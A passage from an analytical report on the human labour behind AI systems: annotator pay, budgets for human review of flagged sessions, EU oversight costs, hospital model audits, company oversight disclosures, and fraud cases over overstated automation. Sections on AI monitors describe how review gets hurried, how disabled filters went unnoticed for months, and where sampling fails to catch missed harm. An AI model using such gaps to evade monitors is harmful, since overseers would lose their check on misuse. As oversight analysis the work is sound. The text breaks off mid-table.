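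It is unclear whether the ACL checklist caused the improvement. A broader score for how fully authors describe annotation was already rising before 2022, and it rose more slowly afterwards. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. Their figures probably overstate how well the field reports annotation, because they chose papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract. A language model extracted the data, and its output on payment amounts matched the human labels in 91% of test cases.

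The audit recorded 26 features of each task but not working time, so it cannot show how often authors report hours. Its own disclosure shows how easily reported hours can be unclear. According to the disclosure, professors gave about 10 hours in total, and the postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students and master's students "each contributed approximately 50 hours overall". The total is 160 hours at about €39 an hour if each group gave 50 hours, or 510 hours at about €12 an hour if each person did. The second rate is below Germany's minimum wage, so the first reading is much more likely, but a table of hours would have removed the doubt.

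*OARelatedWork* (2024), which introduces a dataset of scientific papers, has a better wage disclosure than most. Its two main annotators were students who earned about 185 Czech crowns an hour after tax. That was roughly 1.6 times the minimum wage and somewhat below the national median, so a reader can judge the pay without knowing Czech prices. The paper also reports that a third annotator, a doctoral candidate, worked unpaid.

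Guidance for companies comes closer to measuring time. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, recommends a local living wage as the minimum in its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022). Under the guidelines, a company that pays by the task should time a pilot, counting the time workers spend reading instructions, training and checking their work before submission. At a living wage of $6 an hour, a four-minute task would pay 40 cents, or 50 cents if instructions and checking add a minute. The company should then keep tracking completion times and pay for all completed work except in cases of obvious abuse or fraud.

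Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) lists questions for companies to ask their suppliers, including whether the timing covers every activity a task requires. A company that followed both this document and the sourcing guidelines would have most of the annotation rows of a labour account. It could still miss the time workers spend waiting for tasks, which the sourcing guidelines do not list.

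The guidelines are voluntary. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, says DeepMind helped develop them and has adopted them throughout the organisation. The non-profit has also drafted a template for public reports, described in *Protecting AI's Essential Workers*. Fairwork, an outside project that rates companies on working conditions, assesses pay first against the local minimum wage and then against the living wage.

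These tools cover the people who produce data. Disclosure laws add some figures on moderator staffing and some reports of robotaxi incidents. In the invented invoice service, monitoring, correction and checking by customers make up 65% of the hours and 91% of the cost, yet a company could complete all of these forms without reporting that work.

### Counting without watching

Workers have good reasons to distrust people who time their work. Qin and Cheon describe how the engineer Frederick Taylor used time-and-motion studies to break jobs into small steps and prescribe how workers should do each one. Managers later extended this kind of control to offices by tracking keystrokes and monitoring screens. Well-meant guidance carries the same danger. Partnership on AI wants companies to track completion times so that they can adjust "targets, and compensation". A supplier with those records could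 raise pay when tasks take longer than expected, or raise the quota when some people finish early.

A labour account doesn't need records of individuals, however. The household accounts estimate 300 billion hours of work from about 9,000 diaries, without monitoring anyone at home. For a single AI service, the sample can be much smaller. If people's hours typically differ from the average by about 50%, 100 randomly chosen diaries put the average within about 10% of the true figure. A union or an outside researcher could collect the diaries and give the company only the totals.

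Totals can still lead to cuts that hurt workers. A manager who sees 4,000 hours of standby on the monitoring desk may treat it as waste and cut the shift. Leaving the number out of the account would not prevent this, since the manager already has the payroll, and it would keep customers, regulators and the workers themselves from seeing what the company had cut.

### Work that resists a price

A harder objection is that some contributions lose their meaning when someone counts them. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, faced this problem while organising annotation workshops on news coverage of violence against women. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, many of them activists and journalists. They labelled articles for practices such as victim-blaming, and also changed the categories, found new articles and supported each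 other.

The organisers paid participants because relying on goodwill would have excluded people who could not afford to work for nothing. They paid $60 for a later workshop and its preparatory meeting, and $100 to participants who led discussions. For the annotation that people later did on their own, the organisers debated whether to pay by the article or by the hour. Both seemed unfair, because reading about killings is harder for some people than for others. The organisers also did not want to reward only volume.

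The organisers settled on a base payment of $40 for everyone, plus $50 to $150 for people who had annotated at least five articles. The 28 people who continued annotated between one and 60 articles each. Someone who annotated one article received $40, while someone who annotated 60 received at most $190, or about $3 an article. These payments can't be used to estimate the hours worked, and the organisers intended this.

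Their objection is mainly to pricing the work and to treating its quantity as its worth, so an account can still report hours. The later workshops lasted two hours and had 45 participants, which makes 90 hours before preparation, and stating that total doesn't rank anyone. The account would also include the organisers' own work, since arranging payments across so many countries took a long time and they sometimes advanced the money themselves.

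But a count of hours doesn't reflect that an hour with these articles is harder than an hour of labelling street signs. In their feedback, participants asked for things wages don't cover, such as mentoring, training and public credit. Payne accepts a similar limit for housework and recommends keeping an account in hours alongside the one in money, because money cannot capture everything that unpaid work contributes. For work like this, an AI company could add a written entry giving the number of people, what they had to read or watch, and what support they received, and leave the price column blank.

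## Safety budgets and the cost of human review

A safety budget is the money and staff that a company sets aside to prevent, detect and correct harm from a system. To set one, a manager estimates how much work there will be and pays for that much. If the estimate leaves out part of the work, the company buys less protection than it intended. The shortfall does not show up in its accounts, because it spent what it planned.

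### Ten minutes or three

Suppose customers start a million sessions a day with a company's AI agents. Software flags 0.5% of the sessions as possibly harmful, and a person spends ten minutes reviewing each flagged session. A reviewer spends six hours of an eight-hour shift reviewing.

- Flagged sessions: 1,000,000 × 0.5% = 5,000 a day.
- Review time: 5,000 × 10 minutes = 833 hours a day.
- Reviewers on shift: 833 ÷ 6 = 139.

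Now suppose that the manager who wrote the budget allowed three minutes per review, after timing only the step that looks like reviewing:

| Step | Minutes per flagged session | In the budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the flagged passage and deciding | 3 | Yes |
| Reading the rest of the session for context | 4 | No |
| Recording the decision and the reason | 1 | No |
| Second opinions (five minutes, one case in five) | 1 | No |
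| Appeals and corrections | 1 | No |

The budget pays for 250 hours a day, or 42 reviewers. At the real pace they get through about 30% of the work.

The service runs every day of the week, so 139 reviewers on shift require about 229 on the payroll, allowing 15% for leave, sickness and training. At $30 an hour, they cost $14.3 million a year. The 42 on shift require 69 on the payroll, who cost $4.3 million a year.

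The missing $10 million also distorts the choice of software. If a cheaper filter catches the same harm but flags 1% of sessions instead of 0.5%, it creates another 5,000 reviews a day, which cost $14.3 million a year. A manager who assumes each review takes three minutes expects them to cost $4.3 million, and will buy the cheaper filter if it saves $5 million in licence fees.

### What gives way

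Forty-two reviewers cannot spend ten minutes on each of 5,000 flagged sessions a day. The next table assumes that 100 of those sessions are seriously harmful and that a reviewer who spends ten minutes per session recognises 90% of the harmful ones.

| Response | Sessions reviewed a day | Harmful sessions caught | What the company's records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire all 139 reviewers | 5,000 | 90 | Every alert closed |
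| Review a random 30% | 1,512 | 27 | A backlog that grows by 3,488 a day |
| Raise the alert threshold | 1,512 | 63, if the top 30% of alerts include 70 of the harmful ones | Every alert closed |
| Review everything in three minutes | 5,000 | 50, if hurried reviewers recognise half | Every alert closed |

Only reviewing a random 30% of alerts leaves a visible backlog. Raising the threshold is better than hurrying if the most suspicious 30% of alerts include more than 56 of the 100 harmful sessions, so the company needs to know how well its software ranks alerts.

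People who face many requests often approve them hurriedly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users before it runs commands or changes files, and they approve 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Most of the requests may well deserve approval, so the figure does not measure mistakes. But Anthropic also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The agent-checking experiments found that even unhurried checkers miss a lot.

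The company can also shift the cost to contractors or customers. A contractor paid $1.50 per decision earns $30 an hour at three minutes per decision and $9 at ten. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a test version of misuse monitoring in which Anthropic's software flags possible misuse, while the customer keeps the covered conversations in its own cloud storage and investigates the alerts. Customers who handle sensitive data have good reason to want this, and their staff may recognise a harmless request faster than an outsider, but the review hours still move from the supplier's accounts to the customers'. If the invented company did the same with its 3,488 unreviewed sessions, its customers would take on 581 hours of work a day.

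### The European Commission's allowance

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission estimated the cost of this oversight before it proposed the law in 2021. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2022) supplied the estimates, which were based on the hours each duty would take and an hourly labour cost. The project also included focus groups, expert interviews and an analysis of more than 400 position papers, according to the think tank CEPS's page on the project, which has the same title.

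The study estimated the full cost of compliance for a system worth €170,000 at about €29,300, including about €7,800 for human oversight. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) estimated that the time an organisation using such a system spends on oversight would cost roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

At an assumed €32 an hour, that allowance pays for 156 to 250 hours a year, or about 45 to 70 minutes per working day. A reviewer who takes ten minutes per case could check four to seven cases a day, which is plausible for a firm that hires a few people a month. A bank that reviewed 200 credit applications a day at the same pace would need 7,300 hours a year, at a cost of about €235,000. The Commission's figure is an average over very different uses, so it is a poor guide to the budget of any organisation that makes many decisions.

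Critics at the time objected to the total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, estimated in 2021 that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Renda and two co-authors replied that the study's overhead of 17% applies only to a firm that does none of the required work already. Their defence is reasonable, since a careful bank already employs people to check credit decisions, but it concerns which firms would face new costs and does not establish how long a check takes.

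The Act seldom gives guidance on staffing. It requires suppliers to build systems that people can oversee, and requires the organisations using them to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, finds the Act clear about its aims but much less clear about the duties of organisations that use AI. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Two people must generally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, which doubles the review hours per match.

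These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Regulators will also have to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between simple checklists that may not work and trials that take a lot of resources. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer exists, but not that the reviewer catches faulty decisions. Measuring the share of faulty decisions that reviewers catch to within ten percentage points takes about 96 faulty cases. With an equal number of sound cases mixed in, and ten minutes per case, the trial takes 32 hours of review, between an eighth and a fifth of the hours the Commission's allowance pays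 for. Preparing realistic cases would probably take longer than reviewing them, and an organisation that uses the system in several settings would need a trial in each.

### Hospitals that had to monitor their algorithms

Hospitals met this problem early, because medical algorithms can get worse without anyone changing them. An algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania prompts doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with cancer patients who are likely to die soon. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* (January 2025) reports that during the covid-19 pandemic it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. The oncologist Ravi Parikh, who led the study that found the decline, said the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt the conversation. The error produced no alert, so a hospital that budgeted only for responding to alerts would have missed it.

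The same article, republished in Scientific American as *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, includes a rare figure for the labour. Stanford took eight to ten months and 115 hours of work to audit two models for fairness and reliability, or 57.5 hours per model. A hospital that audited 50 models once a year at that rate would need 2,875 hours, or 1.6 full-time employees. That is a small workload for a big hospital, but the work takes about as long for a small one, which has fewer patients to spread it over.

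The calendar time may be a bigger problem. Over eight to ten months, 115 hours comes to about three hours a week, so most of that time was probably spent waiting for people. A model that went wrong in the first month could have misled doctors for most of a year. Paying for more reviewer hours would not help much if the delay came from getting data or from a few specialists' schedules.

Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asked whether AI would be viable "if it increases the cost of care by 20%". The 20% was hypothetical. Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, doubted that any American health system could validate an algorithm in use in its clinics. Duke's work on Sepsis Watch suggests he was too pessimistic about at least one hospital.

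In a national survey of American hospitals that Paige Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals that did not run these tests may spend little on monitoring because they do none, and a comparison of costs alone would make them look efficient.

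### What AI laboratories disclose

Anthropic has released figures on alert volumes and on how many alerts reach a person. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, covers how much of its research AI performs, how well the company oversees AI agents on its own systems, and how it allocates computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives the oversight numbers:

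- One system checks agents' actions before they happen. It blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August, or roughly one in 47,000.
- Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further look.
- Of those, the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

People therefore read about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Reading 50 transcripts takes just over eight hours a week at ten minutes each, or 50 hours at an hour each, which is less than two full-time jobs. If a reviewer does 30 productive hours a week, reading all 100,000 would take 556 reviewers at ten minutes each, or 3,333 at an hour each.

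Anthropic could afford either number of reviewers. At an assumed $50 per paid hour, 556 reviewers cost $58 million a year and 3,333 cost $347 million. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the larger bill is about half of one percent of annualized revenue. The company also had $131 billion in cash. Better explanations for the small number of human reviews are that trustworthy reviewers who understand this work are hard to find, and that most of the flagged transcripts are probably harmless. The second would justify the small number if the software ranks transcripts well. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how often people find serious problems in transcripts ranked below the top 50, which the reported figures do not include.

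In its post, Anthropic also estimates that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic warns that this share does not measure its overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model. The share is an even worse measure of human review, because a company could double its reviewers or dismiss them all and barely change it.

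Other companies disclose less about staff. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, sent a questionnaire to the nine developers it graded on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), and five replied. It asked roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research. The Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+", while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving numbers. The question covered only researchers and research engineers, so even full answers would have left out the people who review alerts.

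Z.ai also reported a round-the-clock duty roster for emergencies. Staffing one post around the clock would take up to half of a team of ten. The company may instead have staff on call at home or draw on other departments, but the example shows why the number of safety researchers is a poor guide to how many are free for research.

OpenAI told the institute that one of its most capable models reviews the work of its internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and raises an alert when an agent may have gone against a user's wishes or company policy. OpenAI did not say how many alerts this produces or how many people handle them. Its answers also describe what it puts in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and give test results and summaries of outside evaluations as examples. Readers cannot work out from these how many hours or how much money the safety work took.

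The largest sum in OpenAI's answers comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to the company, which has committed an initial $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion due within a year of March 2026. In its answers, OpenAI does not say how the money is split between the two causes, or describe any of it as paying for OpenAI's own reviewers.

### Safety, research or cost of sales

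American accounting rules have no standard line item for safety spending. A company would normally book annotation that trains a new model as research and development, and the review of customers' conversations as a cost of revenue. A reader could not tell from either entry which part was safety work, such as Sama's labelling for OpenAI.

The survey answers and Anthropic's September figures do not show how any of these companies records the cost of annotation or review, so nobody can use them to calculate a safety budget or compare the companies' spending.

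Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

The company's accounts group some costs by type instead of purpose. Sacra, an investment research site, reports a "compute and infrastructure" expense of $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and notes that it covers more than answering customers' requests. It probably also includes the filters that run on customers' conversations, which would be a small part of the total.

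A company could fix this without new accounting rules by adding a voluntary note to its accounts that gives the hours and cost of safety annotation, alert review and testing, wherever it books them. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk staff have, so they could check the hours.

### The case for AI monitors

People who build safeguards could object that this analysis uses the wrong baseline. Humans have never been able to review every alert at the scale of a popular AI service, and software now does much of this review better and more cheaply than an understaffed team would.

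*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude assesses its own conversations for misuse. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment takes only a few more tokens. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, including 94% of the high-priority ones, and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Since June 2026, the method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

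In the invented service of a million sessions, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, twice the number of alerts that 139 reviewers can handle. The saving therefore depends on the priority score, which lets a company send reviewers only a short list of flags.

Office workers cannot realistically read everything their agents produce either. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Non-technical employees would need half the working week to read all of their agents' output. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company. In Claude Code, Anthropic now lets classifiers decide many of the requests that users used to approve by clicking, so people have fewer decisions to pay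 attention to.

A second objection is that requiring a full budget first would delay monitoring. Suppose the invented company refuses to launch its monitoring until it has hired all 139 reviewers, which takes six months. With 42 reviewers and a higher threshold, it could have caught 63 harmful sessions a day from the start, or about 11,500 that it missed by waiting.

Full staffing can also be poor value. The extra $10 million a year raises the daily catch from 63 to 90, or about $1,000 for each additional harmful session caught. That would be cheap for stopping attempts to build a weapon, but a smaller team is a sensible choice if the sessions are attempts to send spam.

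Both objections are sound, but they concern how much review to buy, and a company can make either one only if it knows the full cost. The manager who believed in three-minute reviews did not knowingly choose 63 over 90. The delay argument supports launching with 42 reviewers as long as the company records that they cover 30% of the alerts.

### The work that monitors need

Experts interviewed by KFF Health News suggested that AI could monitor medical AI, with a human specialist watching both, and all of them expected this to cost hospitals more money. Shah asked how many more people it would take, which depends on how much checking the monitor itself needs.

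Suppose an AI monitor ranks the invented service's 5,000 daily alerts and sends the top 500 to people. Suppose also that these include 94% of the harmful sessions, the figure Zhang and colleagues give for high-priority conversations. The 500 reviews take 83 hours a day, which requires 14 reviewers on shift instead of the 139 needed to review every alert.

The monitor dismisses 31,500 alerts a week, of which 42 are harmful. The company can learn this only if people read some of the dismissed alerts:

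| Dismissed alerts read each week | Hours | Harmful ones in the sample, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 | 0.4 |
| 3,000 | 500 | 4 |

With the smaller sample, reviewers would find nothing in about two weeks out of three, and might conclude that the monitor misses nothing. The larger sample takes another 12 reviewers on shift, bringing the total to 26, which is 81% fewer than 139 and well within the budget for 42. AI monitors can therefore bring review within a budget that was otherwise too small. But almost half of the remaining human work is checking the monitor, and a manager who budgets only for the alerts that reach people would leave it out.

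Sampling dismissed alerts cannot reveal harm that the first filter never flagged. If one unflagged session in 100,000 were dangerous, a reviewer would need to read 100,000 on average to find one, which would take about 16,700 hours. The 94% figure has a similar limit. It measures agreement with another AI classifier, so a harmful conversation that both models label harmless does not count as a miss. Companies need other ways to find those cases, such as user reports, investigators who follow known attackers, and testers who try to get past the filters. All of these take human time, and when an investigation uncovers a new kind of misuse, somebody has to write rules for it and retest the monitor.

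Someone also has to check that the monitor is running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the filters were off for 11 months in conversations between Anthropic's models and contractors who gave feedback on them. A setting meant for internal testing had disabled both the blocking and the records that would have alerted reviewers. When the company discovered this, it used a model to scan the stored conversations, and people then audited 62 that it had flagged. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

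No human team could have repeated that scan, since reviewing 133 million conversations at ten minutes each would take 22 million hours. But the gap lasted so long partly because a monitor that is switched off looks the same as one that has found nothing. If a member of staff had sent a harmless test request through each channel every day and checked that an alert arrived, they would probably have found the fault within a day. This takes a few minutes if someone has already listed all the channels, including those that only contractors use.

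## Claims of automation and the work behind them

A manager who believes that a system runs itself will not budget for the people who keep it running, so it matters what sellers mean when they call a system automated. They may mean any of three things:

- The system usually works unaided. The measure is the unaided rate, which is the share of tasks it finishes without human help.
- The system saves labour. The measure is labour hours per unit, compared with the hours people needed before.
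- The system needs nobody, so its labour hours are zero.

A high unaided rate does not prove that a system saves labour, though readers often assume it does. Nor does it prove that the system needs no human work at all, as readers sometimes conclude.

### A clinic's telephone

A hypothetical clinic receives 1,000 calls a day, and receptionists spend three minutes on each, or 50 hours in all. It buys software that books appointments for 90% of callers without a receptionist. The other 100 calls take a receptionist eight minutes each, because the caller is annoyed and has to start again. Someone spends a minute and a half checking each automatic booking against the recording. Two employees each spend eight hours a day updating the software with doctors' schedules and new rules. Together, these tasks take about 52 hours a day.

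| Situation | Unaided rate | Hours helping callers | Hours checking | Hours of upkeep | Total | Compared with receptionists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 calls, every booking checked | 90% | 13.3 | 22.5 | 16 | 51.8 | 4% more |
| The same with better software | 99% | 1.3 | 24.8 | 16 | 42.1 | 16% less |
| 1,000 calls, one booking in ten checked | 90% | 13.3 | 2.3 | 16 | 31.6 | 37% less |
| 10,000 calls, every booking checked | 90% | 133.3 | 225 | 16 | 374.3 | 25% less |
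| 1,000 calls, a person helps with each for one minute | 0% | 16.7 | 0 | 16 | 32.7 | 35% less |

In the top row the software works unaided nine times out of ten and the clinic uses more labour than before. In the bottom row it never works unaided and the clinic uses a third less. The general formula is:

minutes per call = (1 − a) × f + a × c + S ÷ N

Here a is the unaided rate, f the minutes a person spends on a call that needs help, c the average minutes of checking per unaided call, S the daily minutes of upkeep and N the number of calls. An advertisement usually gives only the unaided rate.

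The unaided rate also counts bookings that the software completed incorrectly. If 5% of the 900 automatic bookings were wrong, a clinic that checked one in ten would miss about 40 mistakes a day. Patients would discover them on arrival and spend their own time fixing them.

### Nate

Nate was a New York startup whose app promised to complete purchases on any shopping website with a single tap. In April 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sued Nate's founder, Albert Saniger. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), he raised more than $42 million between 2019 and 2022 while misleading investors about how the app worked.

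In February 2020 an investor asked how often a person had to get involved. Saniger answered that the success rate was 93% to 97%, and above 99% for the customers and websites Nate was targeting. The SEC alleges that contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, were then placing virtually every order by hand. In June 2021, the month Nate finished raising another $34 million, an employee working on automation confirmed in a message to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

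Saniger qualified his answer by saying that he was looking at "the automation piece only" and assuming a user base that represented the whole world. His lawyers could therefore argue that he meant how well one component worked, not how many orders it handled. That would be a strained reading, since the investor had asked specifically about human involvement.

The investor's employee had also successfully bought something through the app, but a buyer could not tell from a test purchase whether software or a person had placed the order. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave staff a list of "VIP" investors whose orders they should complete promptly. The contractors' invoices would have been harder to disguise. An investor who divided the hours on those invoices by the number of purchases would have found the labour without understanding the software.

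Nate had measured its unaided rate. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, which announced parallel criminal charges, that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the rate, sometimes on the grounds that the data was a trade secret. Waymo gave Senator Markey the same reason for withholding how often its cars request help. The reason may be a good one in Waymo's case, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether a company is honest.

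According to the SEC, Nate's automation improved from autumn 2021, when simple programs called bots completed a significant portion of purchases without manual processing. For this later period, the SEC mainly objects that the bots could handle only websites their makers had prepared them for, whereas Saniger had described more capable AI. How much human labour a product uses is a separate question from how advanced its software is, and a company can mislead people about either.

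Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. He pleaded not guilty and was released on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025). In June 2026 both cases were still at an early stage, and the criminal court had set a conference for 5 November, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), an alert from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies in such cases. Saniger is presumed innocent.

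### Presto

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, which takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In a January 2025 order, the SEC (2025) found that the company had told investors that the product eliminated human order taking and needed no intervention in more than 95% of orders.

The rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In the original version of Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, and agents in countries such as the Philippines and India read it and entered every order. In a more advanced version, which Presto began to test at a few restaurants in June 2023, agents still entered about 70% of the orders.

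A restaurant owner could use Presto's number to see how often the restaurant's own staff have to step in. An investor wants to know how much labour Presto has to pay for as it grows, and for that purpose the original version's unaided rate was zero.

Presto's figure for its own technology was also too high on average. In December 2023 the company disclosed that restaurants using this technology completed 85% of orders without help from restaurant staff, and that only some locations reached 95%. The earlier claims of 95% to 99% at its largest customer came from restaurants using another supplier's software. Presto had not verified those figures, and its executives knew that human agents also supported that software, though the SEC does not state how much.

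Several executives saw the problem. One warned in October 2022 against the phrase "automation rate" because it implied that nobody supervised the system. Another complained three months later that Presto was advertising 95% accuracy while the AI did "NONE of the work". That was a slight exaggeration, because the software did transcribe the orders. Presto Voice could have saved labour, as in the bottom row of the clinic table, because a person reading text may well be faster than one who has to talk to the customer. The SEC's order does not include the minutes each agent spent per customer order, which are needed to tell whether it did.

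Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to stop the violations the SEC had found. The SEC considered Presto's poor finances and cooperation and imposed no penalty. By then investors had bought the company's assets to continue the business as a private company, as Presto (2025) announced.

The filings that Presto made after the investigation began are a good model for other companies. By December 2023, Presto had disclosed that human agents handled every order at most locations and about 70% at the test sites, and that restaurant staff did not intervene in 85% of orders. Reporting these figures with their definitions takes little more space than reporting a single misleading one.

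### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Just Walk Out lets customers take goods from a shop and leave without visiting a till. Cameras and sensors record what they take, and software charges them for it. In May 2023 The Information reported that over a thousand people in India were working on the system for Amazon in mid-2022. They labelled footage to train the software and checked some of the sales.

An anonymous source who had worked on the technology behind Amazon's cashier-free stores said that up to 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review, according to Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*. Amazon had aimed for 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*.

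The story went viral in April 2024, when Amazon was removing the system from its Fresh supermarkets, and many people retold it as Indian cashiers watching shoppers on live video. The Information complained that its reporting had been distorted. Amazon (2024) called the reports erroneous and said that its employees label shopping data but do not watch live video to produce receipts. Entrepreneur reported that, according to a spokesperson, staff looked into "a small minority" of visits in which the technology could not determine what a shopper had taken. Amazon also told Scientific American that far fewer people annotated the data than the press had reported, but would not give a number.

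The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's denial that staff watched live does not rule out staff checking recorded video after a sale, and the company acknowledged to The Information that people validated some transactions. One visit might also need several reviews, so 700 reviews could cover fewer than 700 visits. Amazon's "small minority" may describe 2024, after two years of improvement. But only Amazon could resolve the disagreement over numbers, and it has published neither a head count nor a review rate.

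If the anonymous source was right that 70% of sales were reviewed, and each review took two minutes, reviews would have averaged 1.4 minutes per sale. Compared with a cashier who needs three minutes per customer, the system would have saved checkout labour unless reviews took longer than 4.3 minutes each. At Amazon's target review rate, two-minute reviews would have taken 2.4 to 6 seconds per sale. These figures exclude the labelling, which may have been most of the work.

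In its Fresh supermarkets, Amazon replaced the system with Dash Cart, a trolley with a screen. Amazon says people doing a large weekly shop want to see a running total. Customers scan items and weigh produce themselves, which a cashier used to do. The change may suit them, but it moves work from Amazon's paid staff to its customers, so it would look like pure automation in the company's accounts.

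| Product | Claim | What the record shows | Source of the record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate, 2020 to 2021 | 93% to 97% success, above 99% for target users | "Essentially zero" automation | Internal message cited by the SEC | Criminal and civil cases pending in June 2026, not guilty plea |
| Presto Voice, original version | Over 95% of orders without intervention | 0% without a human agent | SEC order | Settled in 2025 without admitting or denying, no fine |
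| Presto Voice, test version | No separate rate | About 30% without a human agent | SEC order | Part of the same settlement |
| Just Walk Out, mid-2022 | Software produces the receipts | Up to 700 reviews per 1,000 sales | One anonymous source | Amazon disputes the account |

### Why so few cases reach a court

The cases against Nate and Presto exist because the gaps between claimed and actual automation were so wide. Prosecutors can explain to a jury the difference between 95% automation and none. They would struggle to make a case against a company that advertised 90% and reached 80% under a slightly different definition, even though twice as many tasks would need human help as advertised.

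American securities law also protects investors, not workers or customers. Presto was a listed company that had to file accurate reports, and Nate had persuaded venture capital funds to buy shares. A private firm that exaggerated only to the clinics or restaurants buying its software would be in neither situation.

Quinn Emanuel describes several other AI cases, including two investment advisers who paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 for claiming AI abilities they did not have. None of these other cases centres on hidden workers. A handful of cases cannot show how common the practice is, and they are a poor guide to the typical company, which probably tells the truth but leaves something out.

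Some hidden labour has a kinder explanation. Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that some companies regard their hidden workers as an interim step while the software improves. Presto did reduce the share of orders entered by agents at its test sites from 100% to about 70% within about a year. An investor may reasonably back such a company, but needs to know that the step is interim and how long it has already lasted.

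### What Anthropic's percentages measure

Anthropic's published figures on its own work are a better example of honest but incomplete claims. In its October 2026 stock market filing, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. It also reported that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

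The first percentage is the share of code that Claude wrote. It leaves out the time people spend deciding what to build, explaining it to Claude, reviewing the result and dealing with faults after release. It also doesn't show that people write less code than before. If output per engineer is 45 times the 2024 level and people write 10% of it, each engineer writes 4.5 times as much code by hand as an engineer produced in total in 2024. At that level of output, handwritten code falls below the 2024 total only if Claude's share exceeds 1 − 1/45, or 97.8%. Engineers don't type 4.5 times as fast as they did two years ago, so Claude's true share is probably well above 90%, or the company counts contributions in a way that makes the two figures hard to combine.

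Reviewing does not scale in the same way. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. People must therefore be reading a much smaller share of the code, with software checking the rest. That may be safe, but its safety depends on the checking, which the percentage of code written by AI does not measure.

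Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate appeared in its September post on the pace of AI development, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. This figure comes closer to measuring autonomy, because whoever leads a project decides what happens next, but it does not measure the share of hours that people no longer had to work.

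The missing number is the oversight ratio P, which compares human effort with and without AI. If the other 74% of the work took as much human effort as before, the saving would be:

saving = 26% × (1 − P)

| Oversight ratio on work that Claude led | Saving in total human effort |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% |
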